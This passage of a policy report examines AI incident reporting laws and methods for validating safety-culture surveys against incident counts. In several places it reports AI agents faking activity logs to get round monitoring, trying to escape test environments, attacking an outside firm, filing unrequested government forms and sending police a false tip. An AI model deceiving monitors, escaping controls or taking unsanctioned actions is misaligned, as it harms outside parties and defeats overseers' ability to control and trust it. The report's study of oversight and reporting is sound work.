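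The fourth category is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Faked activity logs arguably qualify, since OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, not deception, but the state would still have had to accept that the risk of catastrophe had grown. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control among the conduct that the law's term "catastrophic risk" covers. The agents did both, but on a much smaller scale.

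Before passing the bill, lawmakers limited some of its categories to incidents that cause harm. This reduced the burden of reporting but removed most near misses from the state's count. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the office to send the state legislature its first summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027 and one every year after that. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to compare companies. The first may contain few incidents or none. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no developer had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear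 whether anyone was complying. A total of zero could mean that no serious incidents happened that year, that the law's definition excludes most of them, or that companies ignored the law and risked a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Later totals could also fall for administrative reasons. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Companies that followed the federal standard would then no longer have to report to California.

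The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A near miss does not qualify, because the harm must have happened. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the type of incident, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore be reportable under the code if the code covered the model involved, even though it was not reportable in California.

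The US federal government had no comparable process until October 2026, when President Trump's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA, three agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which asks companies to notify the government but is voluntary.

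The federal definition is much broader than California's. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like such an incident. The practices also define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels for sharing information about both.

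A company's agents might, for example, attack one outside firm, wrongly submit 20 government forms and make 50 escape attempts that the company's software blocks. The company might have nothing to report to California, yet share as many as 71 events with the federal agencies under the voluntary scheme. If it chose not to take part in the scheme, its federal count would be zero too.

### Whether near-miss reporting should be compulsory

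The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, prefers to keep near-miss sharing voluntary, while GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants to make it mandatory. GovAI also wants governments to find ways to encourage early and candid reports, so it does not expect a legal duty to be enough by itself.

Aviation offers support for both voluntary and compulsory reporting, since NASA's voluntary system and the EU's compulsory one both collect near misses. But ICAO warns that compulsory systems can produce bare-minimum reports, and that warning would apply to AI as well. A company required to report every blocked escape attempt could comply by filing thousands of one-line entries from which the regulator would learn almost nothing.

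The argument for mandatory reporting is stronger when the aim is to find out how often something happens. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that look hardest and share most will seem to have the most near misses, and a company can seem to have none because it shares nothing. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem only if it also specified how thoroughly companies must search. Anthropic, for example, knew of no incidents before 23 July, so a duty to report only known incidents would have produced no reports from it until then.

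A duty to report near misses also needs a definition that companies and regulators apply in the same way. Investigators can measure how close two aircraft came to colliding, but it is harder to say how close an agent came to escaping when it looked for weaknesses in its test environment and then gave up. The federal definition depends on whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", which two careful companies could easily judge differently. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information among areas that needed more work.

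### Lawsuits, share sales and praise

Companies that disclose incidents give their opponents evidence. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which Hoefer points out could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

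SB 53 gives AI companies that report incidents only limited protection, much less than pilots have when they report to NASA. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but it lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services share them with other parts of government. The attorney general is the official who can seek fines under SB 53.

A stock market listing, which Anthropic filed for in October 2026, can push a company both to disclose incidents and to play them down. A listed company has to disclose risks that matter to investors, so hiding a serious incident could be very expensive if it later came out. But it also has a reason to describe an incident as minor, or to decide that it falls below the threshold for disclosure.

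Rivalry also has mixed effects. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for incidents, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents. Once several companies have disclosed incidents, another disclosure attracts less attention, and a company with nothing to disclose may look as if it hasn't checked.

Companies also want to compare well with their rivals. In July Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed several differences between the two companies' incidents. One was that Anthropic's three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in how the models behaved. Six weeks later, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic withdrew that judgement because it now thought the models had acted recklessly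 and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A database that sorted incidents by cause would have had to recategorise all three.

A company can earn goodwill by being open about problems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency", though Irregular is not a neutral judge, since it is a business partner of Anthropic and built the faulty tests. When OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model that it had temporarily withdrawn from internal use, one of its employees said this was a good sign for safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, agreed that it was good news, but thought it was bad news that such a step counted as good news.

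Disclosing an incident can draw criticism. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay of roughly two months. If the company had never searched for such cases, it would probably have avoided the criticism.

The contractor on the Bay Bridge tied workers' bonuses to injuries. Nothing in the 2026 disclosures suggests that any AI developer similarly ties pay to its incident count. This is weak evidence that none does, because companies rarely publish the terms of their managers' bonuses. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so a damaging disclosure just before a stock market listing could cost them money even if their bonuses do not depend on incident counts.

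## Testing a safety culture measure against AI incident counts

An auditor could ask an AI company's staff whether they feel free to raise concerns, average the answers and publish a score for the company's safety culture. But staff might answer favorably because they like their jobs or own shares, so someone has to check whether the score reflects the safety culture. The usual check is criterion validity, which is how well a measure agrees with an outside outcome it is supposed to predict. An airline can check a pilot aptitude test this way by seeing whether applicants with high scores later fly better.

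People care most about catastrophes, but these are too rare to test a safety culture measure against. Suppose five AI companies each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing one each year. There is a 95% chance that none of them will cause one in ten years, leaving researchers nothing to compare the survey scores with. Even if one company did cause a catastrophe, a useless survey would have had a one in five chance of ranking that company last. Researchers might use counts of lesser incidents instead, since these are much more common and some of the numbers have been public since the disclosures of 2026.

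### Why the expected sign is unknown

Before testing a survey, researchers need to know what a good result would look like. For reported incidents this is unclear, because a better culture can both prevent incidents and lead staff to report more of those that still happen. Suppose it cuts incidents by a% and raises the reporting probability by b%. Then:

new count = old count × (1 − a/100) × (1 + b/100)

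If both changes are small, the count changes by roughly (b − a)%. Here b is a relative change, so a reporting probability that goes from 40% to 44% has risen by 10%.

The table compares a company with a poor culture to three possible versions of a company with a better culture that does the same amount of work.

| Company | Incidents | Reporting probability | Reports | Difference in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
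| Poor culture | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | |
| Better culture, a = 5 and b = 10 | 950 | 44% | 418 | +4.5% |
| Better culture, a = 10 and b = 5 | 900 | 42% | 378 | −5.5% |
| Better culture, a = 10 and b = 11 | 900 | 44.4% | 400 | none |

An accurate survey would always give the better company the higher score. If a is 5 and b is 10, high scores will go with high counts. If a is 10 and b is 5, they will go with low counts. If a is 10 and b is 11, the scores will be unrelated to the counts, as they would be if the survey measured nothing. Unless researchers know roughly how large a and b are, supporters of the survey can explain away any result.

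b − a approximates the percentage change in the count only when both changes are small. If incidents halve and the reporting probability doubles, the count stays the same, although b − a is 50.

The sign of the correlation between safety culture and incident counts is easier to predict when people already report nearly everything, because fuller reporting can then add little to the count. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, but nobody has a comparable estimate for incidents at AI companies.

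### A survey of American nuclear plants

Researchers can also choose outcomes that are hard to hide. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared a culture survey with the performance of 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those in the United States. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 staff rated statements about topics such as management's commitment to safety, the quality of training and whether they were afraid to report their own mistakes. The table gives some of the correlations between a site's average score and its record in the same year and the next. A minus sign means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

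| Outcome | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Electricity output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Accidents leading to lost or restricted work | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |

Unplanned shutdowns and lost output are the hardest of these to hide, because a reactor that stops also stops supplying electricity. The plants measure chemical impurities routinely, so reluctance to report should have little effect on that figure. Since better reporting should barely change these three outcomes, a valid survey should correlate negatively with them. The survey did show negative correlations, and five of the six were statistically significant.

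The links are weak, though. The 2011 correlation with shutdowns corresponds to about 7% of the variation between sites, and with 63 sites the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.49 to −0.02. The correlations for individual parts of the survey were also unstable. Ratings of training had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010, the strongest of any part, but only −0.09 in 2011.

Accidents are easier to leave out of the record, because a manager can often decide whether an injured worker's duties count as restricted. Morrow and colleagues suggested that the accident rate is less relevant to a plant's culture than the other outcomes. Alternatively, plants with a better culture may have had fewer accidents but recorded a larger share of them. Chance could also explain the difference between 0.01 in one year and −0.25 in the next.

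Concerns taken to the regulator are also reports, but here more of them went with a worse culture. Morrow and colleagues thought that staff may go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in their plant's procedures. If so, anyone counting reports at an AI company should count staff reports to managers separately from staff reports to a government office. A good culture should increase the first number and may reduce the second, so adding them together could hide both effects.

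### Which comes first

The 2010 correlations are also hard to interpret because some of the shutdowns happened before the survey. Staff who had just been through a shutdown may have rated their plant lower because of it.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined the results of many earlier studies to try to separate the effect of safety climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on climate. The average correlation was −0.24 between a group's climate and its later injuries, and −0.29 between its past injuries and its later climate. The second correlation is slightly stronger, but Beus and colleagues called the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. An earlier analysis by Clarke found the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.33 for later injuries and −0.22 for past ones. Both effects are probably real, and the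 evidence does not establish which is larger.

AI company staff surveyed at the end of 2026 would have had that year's incidents fresh in their minds, so a low score might partly reflect news of those incidents. To test whether the score predicts incidents, researchers would have to survey staff first and count only the incidents that followed. They would also need to keep the counting period short, because Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when studies counted injuries over longer periods. But a company with few incidents needs a long period to produce a useful count, and its culture may change during that time.

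Based on this and other meta-analyses, He et al. (2019) call safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. That is a fair description of the average, but Beus and colleagues estimated that in individual settings the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18. Differences in reporting may explain some of that range, since injuries are much easier to hide than reactor shutdowns. If firms with a poor climate hide the largest share of their injuries, as on the semiconductor site described earlier, the correlation between climate and actual injuries is stronger than −0.24.

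Staff ratings of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries most dependably, with a correlation of −0.30. Groups that rated safety communication highly later recorded slightly more injuries (a correlation of 0.19). We would expect this if good communication mainly led people to report more, but the figure comes from four small sets of results and could easily be due to chance.

Beus and colleagues also found that a safety climate survey can appear valid because some of its questions measure hazard. Many such surveys include questions about how dangerous the job is rather than how the employer handles the danger. Groups' answers to these questions had a correlation of −0.47 with their past injuries, stronger than the correlation for climate as a whole. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking staff how often agents do something unexpected. The answers would probably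 correlate well with the incident count, so the survey would seem to measure culture while actually measuring hazard.

### Near misses and more serious events at one company

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to testing how reporting affects the result, because it compared the same survey with both near misses and more serious events. The survey covered 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. All the sites used the same definitions and entered their incidents in the same database.

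The statement that the site did a good job of routine housekeeping was the best predictor of incidents. The table gives its correlations with incidents over the following year. Level 1 covers minor incidents, such as a fire that did less than $10,000 of damage, and Level 2 covers more serious ones.

| Type of incident | Near misses | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental releases | −0.10 | −0.28* | −0.42* |
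| Fires and explosions | −0.08 | −0.44* | −0.08 |
| Property damage | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.11 |

Well-kept sites had fewer minor fires and releases, but reported almost as many near misses as other sites. This could be because they had fewer near misses but reported a larger share of them. It could also be because a handful of sites filed most of the reports. The average site recorded nine environmental near misses in the year after the survey, with a standard deviation of 46, so one or two unusual sites could have determined the correlation.

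The study also tested 288 correlations between 12 statements and 24 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and Payne and colleagues found 15. All 15 were negative, and 14 involved either housekeeping or the prompt correction of safety problems, which suggests a real effect. But related outcomes tend to produce false positives in clusters, so this evidence is weaker than the individual results suggest. The worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of damage, were too rare to analyse even across 62 sites.

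### The limit of five companies

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a safety culture survey would be hard to validate even with an ideal outcome measure. Suppose researchers rank five companies by survey score and then by an outcome whose expected direction they know. The companies can be ranked on the outcome in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all equally likely if the survey scores are unrelated to the outcome.

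Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, so a useless survey has a 1 in 120 chance, or 0.8%, of matching the outcome perfectly. Another four orders differ from a perfect match by one swap between neighbouring companies. The chance of a match at least that good is 5 in 120, or 4.2%, just inside the usual 5% threshold. Nine more orders are two such swaps away, and including them raises the chance to 14 in 120, or 12%, which is above the threshold.

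These figures apply only if the researchers predicted the direction of the relationship in advance. They can't do that with raw incident counts, because a valid survey might produce the same ranking as the counts or the reverse. If they would accept either, a useless survey has a 10 in 120 chance (8%) of coming within one swap of perfect agreement or perfect reversal, so only an exact match or an exact reversal would pass the test.

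A good survey would also usually fail. If its true correlation with the outcome were 0.3, about as strong as in the nuclear study, it would rank five companies perfectly or nearly perfectly only about one time in ten. Researchers would need nearly 70 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak. Ten years of data on five companies would be worth much less than one year of data on 50, because a company's managers and habits carry over from one year to the next.

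### Outcomes with a known direction

Researchers can at least avoid the problem of the unknown sign by choosing outcomes that a better culture should clearly raise or clearly lower.

One measure is the share of known incidents that the company found before any outsider did. A company that searches its records and listens to its staff should have a higher share. But the share depends on what is counted. Anthropic found the four incidents in its own tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth case involving an Anthropic model, which gives a share of 80%. Counted by individual runs, the share is 7 out of 16, or 44%. A company that was first to find five of its ten serious incidents could also raise its share from 50% to 90% by logging 40 trivial ones of its own. Counting only incidents that affected someone outside the company would make this harder. Even then, a company that outsiders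 rarely examine would look better than it should.

Delay is another possible measure, best split into the time from an event to its discovery and the time from discovery to disclosure. The first depends largely on monitoring, while the second is better evidence of candour. Averages can make the companies that search hardest look worse. Suppose a company finds ten incidents after two days each, then searches its archives and finds two more that are 200 days old. Its average delay rises from two days to 35, whereas a company that never searched its archives would still have an average of two. The median would be two days in both cases. A company could also shorten its recorded delay by dating discovery from the day a manager confirmed the incident instead of the day of the first alert. An auditor with access to the alert logs could check for this.

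Planted events, like the fake phishing emails described earlier, would also work, since a better culture should raise the share that staff report. At an AI company, an auditor might add fake records of an agent trying to escape its test environment to the queue that staff review, then see how many they report and how far up the company the reports go. The auditor would need to plant about 100 records at each company to distinguish reliably between one that reports 60% of them and one that reports 40%. Managers could cheat by warning staff or by training the company's monitoring software on old test cases. The most revealing time to plant the records might be just before a major release, when a report could cause an expensive delay.

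An auditor could run the same detection software, with the same settings, on the same share of every company's logs. Staff's willingness to report would then not affect the count, so a better culture should mean a lower count. The comparison would be fair only if the companies' agents did similar work, because a company that runs many hacking tests will have more incidents than one that mostly runs customer service. Companies could lower the count by moving risky work to contractors or to machines that keep no logs, or by training models to avoid whatever triggers the software. The auditor would have to keep the settings secret and, when updating the software, run the old version alongside the new one for a while so that better detection isn't mistaken for worse behaviour.

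### Comparing teams within one company

The most practical way to get a larger sample is probably to compare teams inside one company, much as Payne and colleagues compared sites. The teams share definitions, monitoring software and lawyers, so differences in disclosure policy don't affect the comparison. With 40 teams, a correlation of about 0.26 in the expected direction would be statistically significant, whereas with five companies, a rank correlation would have to be at least 0.9.

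Teams still differ in how dangerous their work is, so researchers would have to compare teams with similar tasks. Managers could improve a team's record by blaming its incidents on whoever runs the shared computers. In a team of six, staff may also doubt that their survey answers are anonymous.

A survey that works for comparing teams may not work for comparing companies. If every team in a company is equally afraid of the chief executive, comparing the teams will not reveal that fear. Payne and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Staff at almost all the sites said they could stop unsafe work, so answers to that question varied too little to predict anything.

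A company can also compare itself with its own past. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide*, from a group of US energy contractors, describes one contractor that surveyed its staff in 2017 and 2020 and checked whether changes in its performance data matched changes in the answers. This avoids comparing different kinds of work, but two surveys give only one change per question, and many other things may have changed in those three years.

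### What auditors could add

Most of these outcomes require data that companies do not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to such data, through sources including system logs, internal incident reports, staff interviews and casual conversations with employees. Auditors would periodically assess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, use software to monitor things that change quickly, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. The proposal also calls for protecting audit criteria against gaming.

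Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. So for now, even a count from an auditor's own software would depend partly on the company being honest about which logs exist.

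Survey answers can be worth acting on before anyone has validated the survey. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These results are bad whether or not they correlate with crashes, because these employees' job is to find faults. But without the same survey at other manufacturers, we can't tell whether 29% was exceptional or typical of the industry, including companies whose aircraft did not crash.

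Written policies are easier to obtain than survey answers but are a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, partly on risk culture, including whether leaders set an example and whether staff can speak up. NVIDIA scored 75% on risk culture, Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do. The scores would also be hard to validate against incident counts, because a ranking means little when two-thirds of the companies are bunched near the bottom. Even with 12 well-separated scores, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

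Governments are unlikely to supply the missing outcome data soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

If a survey passed such a test, regulators or investors would probably start using its scores, and companies would have a reason to coach staff on their answers. Goodhart's law applies to surveys as well as counts, so auditors would have to repeat the test once the scores were in use, and compare the survey with what staff said in confidential interviews.
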